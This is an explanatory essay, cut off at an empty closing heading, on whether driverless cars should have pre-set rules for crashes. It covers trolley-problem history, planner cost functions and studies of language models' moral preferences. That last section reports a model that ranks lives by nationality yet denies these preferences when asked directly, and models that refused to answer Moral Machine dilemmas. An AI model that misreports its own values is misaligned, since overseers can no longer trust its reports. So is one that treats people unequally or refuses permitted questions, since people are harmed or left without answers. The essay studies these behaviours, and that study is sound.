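# Should machines be told in advance whom to harm? The dispute over pre-set moral choices in unavoidable accidents

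## What is the dispute about?

Driverless cars and other machines that move among people will sometimes face a harm scenario, in which every option injures someone or risks doing so. Designers can write a rule for these scenarios in advance, but philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about whether they should. Opponents hold that such a rule commits the machine to sacrificing particular people, and that this is worst while the technology still misreads its surroundings. Their critics want makers to build for general safety, put the machines into service, and let buyers, courts and regulators correct them over time. Most of the argument has been about cars. It began appearing in philosophy and ethics journals in 2014, a few years after it appeared in law reviews.

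The German transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car-industry executives. The commission illustrated the problem with a car that comes upon several children playing in a hillside road. The car can go over the edge, which kills the person inside, or continue towards the children. A human driver would decide whether to accept the risk of dying. In a highly automated car, a programmer or a self-learning system has to decide instead. The philosopher Jason Millar devised a similar case, in which a child blocks the mouth of a tunnel on a single-lane mountain road and the car can hit either the child or the tunnel wall. The Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem* explains that the puzzle is about how to program the car, not what its user should do, since the user may have no time to act.

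Human drivers and programmers make their decisions at different times. Schuster (2023), in *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice*, observes that people in real danger on the road can hardly deliberate and often act "reflexively". They are unlikely to be prosecuted unless their own negligence caused the danger. A programmer decides months or years earlier, about an accident that may never happen and people nobody can yet identify. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, points out that human reactions are often too slow for the car to hand over control at the last moment, so it needs its instructions beforehand.

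Those instructions can be numbers. The planner, the part of a driving system that compares possible paths, scores each path with a formula called the cost function and picks the one with the lowest score. Suppose a much simplified formula multiplies each person's chance of dying by a weight for that kind of person, then adds up the results. On the hillside road, carrying on would certainly kill three children, and leaving the road would certainly kill the car's one passenger. If everyone has a weight of one, carrying on scores three and leaving the road scores one, so the car leaves the road. If the designers instead give the passenger a weight of four, leaving the road scores four and the car carries on. A pre-set choice is any such rule or weighting, fixed before the event, that determines who bears the risk in a harm scenario. Selective sacrifice is harm that falls on particular people,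 or kinds of people, because a design directs it to them.

### Where the thought experiments came from

Lawyers posed such puzzles long before anyone could build a self-driving car. In 1915 the German jurist Josef Kohler imagined a motorist who could no longer stop but could still steer, with people ahead, to the left and to the right who could not get out of the way. He asked whether a court may punish the driver for killing A when B or C would have died had the car gone straight on, and he thought it certainly may not. Kirchmair (2023) stresses this question in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*.

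Hans Welzel, a German criminal lawyer, moved the problem to a railway in 1951 to test the limits of blame. A freight wagon breaks loose on a steep mountain line and runs down towards a full passenger train standing in a station. At the last minute, an official throws the points and sends the wagon into a siding, where it kills three workers, as the official foresaw. German criminal law separates a justified act, which is lawful, from an excused one, which is unlawful but goes unpunished. Most German scholars excuse the official without justifying the act. Schuster recounts how courts discussed this excuse in post-war trials of doctors who had handed over psychiatric patients to Nazi killing centres and claimed, in many cases dishonestly, that doing so had saved the rest.

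The philosophical cases had a different purpose. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) examined a Catholic doctrine that a person may sometimes knowingly cause a harm that it would be wrong to aim at. Foot compared two cases. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another, and five men are working on one track and one man on the other. In the second, a judge can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases one death would save five people, yet most people think the driver should steer towards the one man and are appalled at the idea of the judge framing an innocent man.

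The doctrine explains the difference by intention, since the judge needs the man dead and the driver does not. Foot came to prefer an explanation based on two kinds of duty. The driver faces two negative duties, or duties not to injure, and cannot keep both, so the driver should do the least injury possible. The judge would be breaking a negative duty to perform a positive one, a duty to give aid, which generally does not weigh as much.

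Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, named the trolley problem in a 1976 paper, as Jacobin's *Judith Jarvis Thomson (1929–2020)* (2020) recounts. In that paper, a man called George stands on a footbridge above the track. He knows that only a heavy weight will stop the trolley, and the only one available is a fat man standing nearby. Turning a trolley towards one person seems permissible and pushing the fat man does not, although each would kill one person to save five. To explain the difference, Thomson proposed that it matters whether someone redirects a threat by acting on the threat itself or by acting on a person. In 1985 Thomson added a bystander at the points, who has no duty to steer and could leave the five to die. If the bystander may turn the trolley too, Foot's contrast between duties cannot be the whole explanation.

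None of the four was writing about how to program a machine. Kohler and Welzel judged one person's conduct after the event (ex post), whereas designers adopt a software rule before anyone knows who will be hurt (ex ante). Kirchmair notes that Foot and Thomson took the right answer in each story for granted and looked for the principle behind it. Researchers only later used such stories to find out what a car should do, most visibly in the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey of more than two million people. Nyholm adds that the trolley cases leave out most of what matters on a road, because they include only a few considerations, set aside legal and moral responsibility, and assume that everyone knows what each option will bring about. The cases can still help to stress-test a proposed rule, roughly as the engineer Noah Goodall recommends.

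### The argument against pre-set choices

Written out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. A rule for harm scenarios is deliberate. Its authors have time to think, which a driver in an emergency lacks.
2. To write the rule is to choose who loses: the passenger, the pedestrian, the smaller group.
3. The machine cannot yet judge reliably whether the case in front of it is one that the authors had in mind.
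4. Nobody is entitled to decide in advance that one innocent person shall die for the sake of others.
5. So anyone who writes the rule endorses a sacrifice that nobody was entitled to make, and accepts that the machine may carry it out by mistake.

Wan and Zhan (2021) argue in *The Controllability of Planning, Responsibility, and Security in Automatic Driving Technology* that anyone facing a trolley case must accept a loss whatever they decide. A system needs a program to decide such cases, so its designers build the loss in. Wan and Zhan call decisions with a "pre-set of loss" unacceptable to the public and to government, and they expect the dilemma to vanish once designers leave such presets out. As part of their evidence, they report that the German commission forbids systems with "loss prediction", but its twenty rules contain no such ban, and one of them accepts that general programming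 to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

Many people accept the premise about deliberation, including some who do not accept the conclusion. In a passage that appears in Slaw's *Can a Self-Driving, Autonomous Car Really React in an Accident?*, the philosopher Patrick Lin contrasts a driver's panicked swerve with the same manoeuvre written into code, which "looks more like premeditated homicide". Wörner argues in *Der Weichensteller 4.0* ("The Switchman 4.0", 2019) that German law excuses Welzel's official because of the extreme pressure of the moment, and that the excuse is not available to a programmer at a desk, who is under no such pressure. On a page from Stanford CIS, Lin argues that designers have time to get the decision right, so they bear more responsibility for bad outcomes and cannot assume that the ethical problems will resolve themselves. If that is correct, the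 deliberateness of the choice calls for care but does not justify refusing to choose.

Evidence on the third premise comes from the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which found in 2017 that no system had all the information it would need to assess an accident's impact reliably, at least not in the form that textbook cases assume. Lin, in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, likewise declined to offer definitive answers at such an early stage. These judgements reflect the engineering of their time, and better engineering can overturn them. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* makes a more durable point by describing driving as a sequence of decisions under uncertainty rather than a single choice between two outcomes. Foot made a similar point in 1967 when she noted that in real life the man on the narrow track might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel and survive.

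The argument then depends on the fourth premise, about entitlement. This premise rules out offsetting, which means justifying the sacrifice of one life by the saving of several. It is most persuasive when the person sacrificed did nothing to create the traffic risk. Schuster gives the example of a driver of a full school bus who avoids a deadly obstacle by running over a pedestrian on the pavement. German law may excuse the driver but does not treat the act as justified. Kirchmair agrees that carmakers and private individuals are not entitled to decide such matters, but he argues that legislators are, because declining to save as many people as the technology could save also means letting people die.

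### The case for learning through use

The opposing argument starts from the roads as they are:

1. Harm scenarios in which a special rule would change the outcome are rare.
2. Delay costs lives, because human drivers go on killing people whom safer machines would have spared.
3. Markets and courts already put a price on harm, so makers have reason to reduce it without a rule about victims.
4. So makers should design for general safety, deploy, and refine the behaviour of their machines through use.

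There is little good evidence about how rare these situations are. Schuster reports the car industry's promise that they will hardly ever occur, but the industry has an interest in that forecast. Kirchmair replies that millions of cars covering enormous distances will meet even very unlikely situations. Both can be right, because an event can be too rare to matter to any one buyer and still happen somewhere every year. How much a rule for such an event matters then depends on how many lives it would change.

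In 2021 traffic killed 2,562 people in Germany and 42,915 in the United States. Schuster cites official German statistics attributing 88.0 per cent of accidents to human misbehaviour. Automation would not necessarily prevent that many, since machines make errors of their own. The death toll counts against pre-set choices only if working them out delays deployment, which it might. Having no rule can also cause delay. Schuster warns that the unresolved dilemma could become an obstacle to innovation, because no manufacturer or programmer wants to risk a manslaughter charge.

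The third premise relies on market and legal feedback. Market feedback is pressure on designs from buyers, riders, insurers and investors; legal feedback is pressure from lawsuits, recalls, permits and penalties. The policy analysts Adam Thierer and Ryan Hagemann are the best-known advocates of market feedback, and the legal scholar Bryan Casey of legal feedback. Early accidents illustrate refinement through use, with companies promising corrections after a crash. When one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California in February 2016, Nyholm recounts, Google accepted partial responsibility and promised to update its software. That May, a man died when his Tesla, in "autopilot mode", struck a white truck that the sensors had missed. Tesla denied responsibility but also promised improvements.

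Neither camp wants engineers to rank victims today, so the two are closer on immediate practice than their rhetoric suggests. They disagree about what may emerge later. Schuster expects that cars programmed purely to minimise harm would sell badly against cars that protect their occupants at other people's expense. If he is right, market feedback could lead to cars that selectively sacrifice pedestrians, even though no one argued for it. An opponent of pre-set choices would object to that outcome as strongly as if a programmer had specified it from the start.

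### Wrong, or too early?

Much of the confusion comes from mixing up whether a pre-set choice is wrong with whether it is premature. One way to separate them is to imagine that the hillside car had perfect sensors, and could count the children in the road without error and predict with certainty that the fall would kill its passenger. Objections that would no longer apply are about maturity, meaning whether a system perceives and predicts well enough for a rule about harm to work as intended. Those that would remain are about entitlement, meaning whether anyone has the right to make such a choice in advance.

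Wörner's objection would remain even if the car's calculations were accurate. In her example, five teenagers run into the road, and the car can spare them only by swerving into a mother and child. She holds that the programmer may not order the swerve, and accepts that the lawful program therefore drives into the teenagers. Better technology would resolve the German commission's doubts about impact assessment, but not its complaint that a programmer's decision, even a correct one, remains "an external decision" imposed on the person in the car.

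Each question also requires a different kind of evidence. Crash records and sensor tests can show whether a system is mature, but they cannot establish that a company or a state may choose who dies. The case for learning through use is mostly about timing and method, so someone could accept that harm scenarios are rare and that delay causes deaths, and still hold that no car should ever be programmed to hit a bystander.

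The technology also becomes mature enough for different rules at different times. The Ethics Commission was willing to put human life ahead of property immediately, although it could imagine exceptions, such as a collision that causes a road tanker to spill its oil or brings down a city's power grid. It reasoned that a rule engineers could implement now, and that would help in most cases, was better than a more refined one they could not yet build. A rule that weighs one group of people against another requires far more from the sensors, and it also faces the objection about entitlement.

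## Does a machine choose whom to harm even if nobody programs the choice?

If makers leave out pre-set choices, as someone who objects to them might ask, a car will still do something when it faces an unavoidable accident. Its response will depend on parts of the software that its designers may have written for other reasons.

### From sensors to steering

Driving software usually works in four stages. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, each with a position, speed and type. Prediction estimates where those objects will be over the next few seconds. The planner then chooses a path, and control turns that path into steering, braking and acceleration. The cycle repeats with new readings, so the car plans many times before an impact.

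A car's planning software cannot take into account anything the sensors miss, and it can use only the distinctions that the perception software makes. If the perception software has a category for pedestrians but none for children, the planner cannot treat a child differently from an adult. A designer who adds the category makes that possible. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, cites a profile of Google's driverless-car team, whose engineers had to ask what the car should do if a cat, a deer or a child ran into the road.

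Prediction affects the outcome less visibly. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner in which a neural network forecasts each road user's most likely path and a spread of less likely ones. The planner calculates the probability of collision by comparing that spread with the car's own path. Suppose such a network had learned that adults usually jump clear of a braking car but that people with walking sticks do not. The planner would then calculate a lower probability of collision for paths towards adults without sticks, and the car would take those paths more often. This could happen even if the forecast were accurate and nobody had ranked the two groups.

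Control cannot favour one person over another, but the tyres and brakes determine which paths are possible at all.

### How a cost function ranks people

Most of the ranking happens in the planner. A general form of its cost function is:

*cost of a path = Σ (wᵢ × pᵢ × hᵢ) + comfort + progress*

The sum includes everyone the path might hurt, including the car's occupants. For each person *i*, *p* is the probability of a collision, *h* is the expected injury on a scale from zero to one, and *w* is the weight given to that person. The comfort term grows with hard braking and sharp turns, and the progress term grows with delay.

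Geisslinger and colleagues published the code of a working planner of this kind. It estimates the risk to each road user on each candidate path. To estimate injury, it begins with the change in speed that a crash would force on each party, which for party A is:

*change in A's speed = (mass of B ÷ combined mass) × relative speed*

By this formula, a 1,500-kilogram car that hits a standing 75-kilogram pedestrian at 36 km/h changes the pedestrian's speed by about 34 km/h and its own by less than 2 km/h. Curves fitted to American crash records, one for people inside vehicles and another for people outside them, then convert the change in speed into a chance of serious injury. The designers deliberately left out age and gender.

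*RACP* (2024) describes another risk-based planner that also computes severity from masses, speeds and the angle of impact, but leaves out how vulnerable the road user is. It adds up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and tracking, so in principle enough discomfort could outweigh a small risk of injury. The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues drops the comfort and progress terms as soon as no acceptable path remains, and then chooses by risk alone.

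A hypothetical example with invented numbers illustrates the effect of the weights. A pedestrian steps into the road too close for the car to stop. If the car brakes in its lane, the pedestrian has a 0.18 chance of dying and nobody else is in danger. If it swerves, its occupant has a 0.09 chance of dying and a cyclist at the roadside has a 0.03 chance. Each figure combines the chance of a collision with the chance that it is fatal. The example ignores comfort and progress.

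With equal weights, braking scores 0.18 and swerving scores 0.12, so the car swerves. If the designers give the occupant a weight of *w*, swerving scores 0.09*w* + 0.03. That exceeds 0.18 once *w* is greater than 0.15 ÷ 0.09, or about 1.67, and the car then brakes into the pedestrian. Other adjustments have the same effect:

| Weights | Cost of braking | Cost of swerving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
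| Everyone counts equally | 0.18 | 0.12 | Swerve |
| The occupant counts double | 0.18 | 0.21 | Brake |
| The cyclist counts four times, as an uninvolved third party | 0.18 | 0.21 | Brake |
| The pedestrian counts 40 per cent less, for stepping out | 0.108 | 0.12 | Brake |

The last three settings produce the same manoeuvre but express different moral views. One favours the customer, one protects the bystander and one penalises carelessness. A witness to the crash could not tell which setting the vehicle had used, and an investigator could find out only by examining the weights or running a series of tests with different people at risk.

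Leaving the weights out of the formula is the same as setting them all to one, and equal weights still put more risk on some kinds of people than on others. Goodall points out that if a car programmed to minimise total harm had to hit one of two vehicles, it would hit the one with the better safety rating. If the formula counted the cost of damage instead, the car would hit a motorcyclist wearing a helmet rather than one without, since the helmet makes an expensive brain injury less likely. People would bear extra risk because they had paid for protection, even though no line of the code refers to them.

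Designers also decide whose perspective to use when estimating risk. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that existing planners use only the car's own. When a car cuts in from another driver's blind spot, its planner may have little uncertainty about the car's path, while the other driver does not know the car is coming. In 683 simulated scenarios at junctions, at merges and on a highway, they compared the usual approach with one that averages risk estimates from the perspectives of the car and other road users. Averaging raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent.

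Those percentages may not hold in real traffic, because the other vehicles in the simulations did not react to the car and the researchers had to set by hand how uncertain other road users were about it. Still, an engineer who adopts the usual formula shifts risk from the customer to everyone else, probably without intending to.

### Braking in lane

A rule that avoids this arithmetic is to brake as hard as possible and never swerve. Davnall (2019) argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* that this is always the least risky response when only one vehicle is involved, and quotes the Google engineer Andrew Chatham, who said the answer "is almost always 'slam on the brakes'".

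Davnall's argument starts with tyre grip. A rolling tyre grips better than a sliding one, but it can transmit only so much force before it starts to slide. Braking and turning both draw on that limited grip, so a car already braking as hard as it can must brake less in order to turn, or it will skid. Braking less means hitting something faster. In one study that Davnall cites, a pedestrian's risk of death at 50 km/h was more than twice the risk at 40 km/h and more than five times the risk at 30 km/h. A skid can turn into a spin, which exposes the side of the car. In another study, 3 per cent of drivers died in frontal impacts at 30 mph, against 25 per cent when another vehicle struck the side of their car.

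The other half of the argument is that the car lacks the information to justify swerving. It would need evidence that the people in its new path mattered less, or were fewer, by enough to make up for the extra danger. A car's sensors scan a crowd from the side and cannot count the people at the back. Pedestrians may also leap in any direction when a car veers towards them. Davnall could accept the arithmetic in the illustrative example and still deny that any car could rely on the figures of 0.09 and 0.03.

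The tyre argument shows that swerving reduces braking, but the reduction can be small. Braking and turning forces act at right angles, so a tyre that uses half its grip for turning still has about 87 per cent left for braking. If a car travelling at 50 km/h can slow by 8 metres per second every second and a pedestrian is ten metres ahead, the car hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h under full braking. If it uses half its grip for turning, it reaches the same point at about 27 km/h but up to 1.8 metres to one side, which could be enough to miss. A real car would move less far sideways because steering forces take time to build up.

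Davnall would reply that the car must first be sure of the road's grip, the surface of the verge and the pedestrian's next move. Better sensors and maps would weaken this reply, because it depends on what the car can know and not on the physics of friction. Davnall limits the claim to present technology and what can reasonably follow from it, but doubts that sensors will ever detect small variations in a road's grip.

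Cases with several vehicles are harder. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, describe a heavy truck that leaves its lane and heads straight for a car carrying five people. The car can escape only by mounting the pavement, where an elderly pedestrian is walking. Even a complete stop would do little to protect the five. Davnall calls this perhaps the most difficult problem of its kind and accepts that, with enough distance and a low kerb, mounting the pavement and then braking may be safer for the occupants. In another of Davnall's cases, a loose tarpaulin blows in front of a car with a large truck close behind. A full emergency stop would risk a crash with the truck to avoid hitting a sheet of plastic. Davnall concludes only that the braking rule is good enough to be worth considering when other vehicles are involved.

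Even where it works, the rule is itself a pre-set choice about who will suffer, because it puts the risk on whoever is in the lane ahead and spares people on the pavement. It has a clear advantage for anyone worried about selective sacrifice, because it is based on places and needs no information about the people in them. It also makes the car easier for others to predict. But the car will sometimes hit several people when it could have harmed fewer.

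### Leaving it to chance

Another way to avoid preferring anyone is to choose at random. In the example, a coin toss between braking and swerving gives the pedestrian a 0.09 chance of dying, the occupant 0.045 and the cyclist 0.015. The expected number of deaths is 0.15, compared with 0.12 if the car always swerves. The two manoeuvres are equally likely, but the pedestrian faces twice the occupant's risk.

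A designer could instead give the pedestrian and the occupant the same risk. If *q* is the probability of braking, that requires 0.18*q* = 0.09(1 − *q*), so *q* is one third. Each then has a 0.06 chance of dying, the cyclist has a 0.02 chance, and the expected number of deaths is 0.14. Someone has to choose between these lotteries beforehand, and the second requires the same injury estimates as an ordinary cost function.

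Choosing a path at random could also introduce an unintended bias. A planner compares many candidate paths, and most of them may be slightly different swerves. If it had ten swerving paths and one braking path, and each was equally likely to be chosen, it would swerve ten times out of eleven. To avoid this, the designer would have to group the paths first, and the grouping would determine the odds.

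Leaving the choice to chance has a moral appeal, because nobody could say that the maker had picked out the pedestrian, and no group would always be the one harmed. But the expected number of deaths would be higher, and other road users could not anticipate what the car would do in an emergency.

### Writing nothing

Makers might also write no rule at all. Nyholm and Smids reject this, arguing that failing to program a response to unavoidable accidents means "knowingly relinquishing" a responsibility to try to control what happens in traffic. Their argument depends on planners having time to decide, which drivers lack. Nyholm later compared the belief that such programming is unnecessary with the belief that the Titanic was unsinkable and needed no lifeboats.

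Handing control back to a human is usually too slow to help. Goodall notes that American highway designers allow drivers 200 to 400 metres to notice and react to something unusual at 100 km/h, or 7 to 14 seconds. The radar of the time could detect objects about 9 seconds ahead. Obeying every traffic law is not enough either. In an example Goodall takes from Patrick Lin, a fallen branch blocks the lane, and a strictly law-abiding car waits for someone to clear the branch rather than cross the double yellow line, although any sensible driver would go round.

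When nobody writes a rule for harm scenarios, the car's choice depends on the formula its planner uses for ordinary driving. Suppose this formula penalises every collision equally, regardless of injury. If one path carried a 60 per cent chance of hitting a pedestrian and the other a 70 per cent chance of hitting an empty parked van, the car would drive at the pedestrian. Its designers would have caused this by leaving out a measure of injury, without ever deciding that a person was worth no more than a van.

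Geisslinger and colleagues tested the effect of such an omission in 2,000 simulated scenarios with three planners: one that ignored risk, one that minimised only the car's own risk, and one that they had built to share risk fairly. Looking at the highest risks that arose, they found that the planner that ignored risk put every group of road users in more danger than the other two did, so in these tests leaving risk out did not achieve neutrality between groups.

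That supports Nyholm and Smids against a maker who has not thought about the matter, but it does not show that every car needs a special accident program. A maker might study the question carefully and find that such a program would do more harm than good. That maker could leave the accident behaviour unspecified without giving up responsibility for it.

### When the car learns from examples

Machine learning makes that possibility more realistic. In traditional software a programmer writes each step, but in machine learning the programmer supplies examples, or rewards for good results, and the software develops its own way of getting those results. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, compare this to training a dog, since nobody can teach a dog to sit by wiring its brain.

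Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers who disagree about how many of a car's training examples should show unavoidable accidents. The first wants to train for ordinary driving because such accidents are so rare. The second replies that it is still extremely important for the car to do the right thing in them. The first answers that too much accident training could make the car worse at ordinary driving and even cause it to have more accidents.

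Both programmers may want to save as many lives as possible. Suppose that over some very long distance, a car trained only on ordinary driving gets into 100 unavoidable accidents and kills an average of 1.5 people in each, or 150 in all. A car with extensive accident training chooses better and kills an average of 1.3 people per accident, but it drives slightly worse and gets into 120 accidents over the same distance, killing 156 people. The first car kills fewer people overall, even though it will sometimes hit five people when it could have hit one.

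Basl and Behrends conclude that engineers cannot infer how to train a car for a trolley case from the correct verdict about that case alone. Their argument depends on a trade-off between accident training and ordinary driving, which they assume but do not measure. If engineers could add accident training without making ordinary driving worse, perhaps by using more simulated data or a separate emergency system, the first programmer's argument against it would fail. People also still make the ethical decision in this case, because the programmers choose the training mix knowing that a car trained on no accident examples "will still generate behaviors" in accidents.

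Heather Roff's paper for Brookings finds the moral choice in another part of the training. Roff expects many cars to use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and gradually favours the actions that earn most. The car never knows its surroundings completely. It keeps a running estimate of them, called a belief, and learns a policy that links each belief to an action. The value function gives the total reward to expect from a given belief onwards, with later rewards counting for less than immediate ones. In symbols, the car learns to maximise the expected value of:

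*r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …*

Each *r* is the reward at one step, and *γ* is a number below one that shrinks rewards further in the future.

Rewards of this kind can determine how much harm counts against other goals without mentioning victims. If a car loses 10,000 points for a collision and one point for each second of delay, then, ignoring the discount for time, it will save a second whenever doing so adds less than a one-in-10,000 chance of a collision. If the penalty is the same for every collision, the car loses no more points for hitting five people than for hitting one. An engineer may have chosen these figures because they made the car drive smoothly in tests, yet they also determine how much danger the car creates and whether the number of victims matters.

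Roff also explains why such a car cannot work out the right answer to a trolley case by itself. Engineers would have to simulate the case hundreds or thousands of times and tell the software which outcome was right. This kind of learning takes many failures. One team at Carnegie Mellon University let a small drone crash 11,500 times to teach it to navigate. Roff finds it repugnant to treat moral dilemmas as optimisation tasks and wants designers to explain openly how their systems trade one objective against another, which would show how much harm a system accepts but would not eliminate that harm.

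Some newer systems merge the four stages into an end-to-end model, a single network that turns camera images directly into a path or into steering and braking. It may contain no separate list of people and no weight that an inspector could read. If it learns by imitating human drivers, it may pick up their emergency habits, including any tendency to protect themselves. Vision-language models, which handle both images and text, can describe a scene and give reasons for a manoeuvre. *DriveRX* (2025) presents a model of this type for several driving tasks. A reward model scores its answers during training, but people still specify what counts as a good answer.

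*CARE-Drive* (2026) proposes a way to test whether reasons given in words change what such a model does. In its main example, the car is behind a cyclist on a road where overtaking is forbidden, so safety, legality, comfort and efficiency conflict. Researchers choose a model and a prompting method, then hold both constant while they vary the circumstances, such as the time until an oncoming car arrives, whether there is a vehicle behind, and how much of a hurry the passenger is in. Comparing decisions made with and without the human reasons shows whether those reasons affect what the car does, which a considerate-sounding explanation alone would not show.

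### How language models value lives

If car makers build on general-purpose language models, the cars could inherit preferences that no car engineer chose. Several groups have looked for such preferences by giving models moral dilemmas.

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) put the dilemmas of the Moral Machine survey to 52 models and compared their answers with human ones, using a statistical method that separates the influence of each feature, such as age or the number of people. Commercial models, and open models with more than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), came relatively close to human judgments. Among the open models, larger ones were closer. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement with human judgments improves predictably with model size, following a power law.

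A model's agreement with human answers is not necessarily reassuring. Davnall notes that people in the original survey generally preferred the car to hit a criminal rather than an ordinary adult, and slightly preferred it to hit an ordinary adult rather than an executive or an athlete. A model that reproduced human opinion perfectly would also reproduce those preferences, which are what people fear from selective sacrifice.

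Tests with driving scenes found large differences between models. *Evaluation of Safety Cognition Capability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) classified the answers to ethical dilemmas as egoist, altruist or utilitarian. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave utilitarian answers 91 per cent of the time. Phi-3.5-Vision gave egoist answers every time, and DeepSeek-VL-7B gave altruist ones 99 per cent of the time. Two sizes of the same model also differed. The smaller Qwen2-VL gave egoist answers in 87 per cent of cases, and the larger one gave utilitarian answers in 99 per cent. These models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. But a carmaker that replaced one Qwen2-VL model with the other could have changed most of the car's answers without rewriting a rule.

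*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that some models frequently refused to answer Moral Machine dilemmas in early tests, which the researchers attributed to built-in safety mechanisms. If a system driving a car refused in the same way, the car would still be moving, so whatever the system did next would serve as its answer to the dilemma.

The best-known study of this kind did not concern driving. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500 and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. They asked each question in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first. From the replies they estimated an average score, *μ*, and a spread, *σ*, for each outcome. The probability that a model picks outcome *x* over outcome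 *y* is then:

*P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))*

Here *Φ* is the standard bell-curve function that turns a difference in scores into a probability. If such scores predict a model's choices well, the choices are consistent. Larger models were more consistent, and the largest had circular preferences (preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*) less than 1 per cent of the time.

To compare lives, the researchers varied the number of people in each outcome and fitted a curve for each country, *U(N) = a ln N + b*, in which the score *U* rises with the logarithm of the number of people *N*. They could then calculate how many lives in one country had the same score as a given number in another. GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as roughly ten American lives. It also ranked lives in the United States below those in China, and those in China below those in Pakistan.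 Mazeika and colleagues add that the same model may deny these preferences when asked directly. OpenAI probably did not want this ranking, so the result is good evidence that training can produce a ranking of lives that nobody intended.

The exact rates are much less certain. They come from fitted curves, not from one question about ten Americans and one Japanese person, and they change with the setting of the question. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated the method with five models and 50 outcomes. They sometimes asked the question on its own and sometimes made the choice part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed, but for the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the settings was 2.47 times the smallest. The order of human lives in different regions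 was among the least stable results.

In one example, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region. It did so for six of seven regions in the school-essay setting, two in the video setting and none in the other three settings.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a related problem in a more ordinary setting. They asked six models for numerical judgments about flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much a person would be willing to pay, and no single scale of value could reproduce the answers. A planner needs such numbers because its cost function must specify how much worse one outcome is than another, not merely which is worse. An engineer who asked a language model for the weights could therefore get different weights from different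 questions.

Stated preferences may also have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed that seven models made consistent choices between outcomes, including lives saved in different countries. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks presented as a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. When the prize was an outcome the model had ranked highly, independent judges preferred its work 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try hard raised the figure to 76.8 per cent, which shows that the judges could detect better work.

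In the same experiment, when the prize was something generally harmful, the models' work beat work done with no prize only 40.5 per cent of the time. That is a reason not to dismiss values altogether, since outcomes can affect behaviour in some circumstances even if the finer rankings do not. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models picked their highest-scoring option in more than 60 per cent of open-ended questions. But they were still asking models to state a choice, whereas Zhou and Ackerman measured whether a preference changed the quality of other work.

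None of these experiments put a model in control of a car that was about to crash. A driving system has no obvious way to learn a pedestrian's nationality, and it works with positions, speeds and uncertain forecasts rather than sentences about who will die. Control software may also restrict what a language model can make the car do. The results of Trhlik and colleagues suggest that a driving setting would itself change a model's answers, in a direction that nobody can infer from school essays. The experiments do show that a model can treat people unequally even when nobody has told it whom to favour.

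### What "not pre-setting" can mean

If a car's software is the same before and during an emergency, some combination of code, learned numbers and chance already determines how the car will respond when it enters traffic. Under the broad definition used here, weights of one, a braking rule and a lottery are all pre-set choices. So is a trained network, although its makers may be unable to say whom it will put at risk. Makers could avoid pre-set choices in this sense only by not building the car.

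Narrower demands do make sense. One is that the software should ignore personal characteristics such as age, sex or wealth. A planner can do this and still treat a cyclist differently from a driver, because the same impact injures the cyclist more. Another is that emergencies should have no separate rule, so the car uses the same formula in them as in ordinary driving. Supporters of learning through use usually want something like this. It is achievable, but someone must still decide how much weight the formula gives to injury and whose risk it counts.

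Saying that nobody programs the choice might also mean only that no designer intended a particular person to suffer. That can be true even of a car that reliably protects its occupant by putting cyclists at risk, as the planners that Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise might do. The lack of intent may matter for blame, but it doesn't show how much danger cyclists face.

An inspector can check the narrower demands by reading the code if the weights are written into it, but a learned system's behaviour has to be tested. A tester could run the same simulated emergency many times and change only the pedestrian, replacing a young man with an old one, or a person in a suit with someone of the same size in work clothes. If the car's path changed consistently, the system would be treating those people differently, whether or not anyone had programmed it to. An old man is more likely to die in the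 same collision, so the tester would also have to decide whether a car may take that into account.

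## Is fixing the choice in advance the same as sacrificing someone?

Every driving program determines in advance what a car will do in an emergency. If that alone amounted to sacrificing someone, nobody could build a driverless car without doing it, so the moral objection must be narrower. People who raise it usually treat four complaints as one: the harm is premeditated, the car targets particular people, a whole fleet repeats the same choice, and a stranger decides whether the person in the car lives. Some of these complaints can apply to a rule when others don't.

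### What the charge contains

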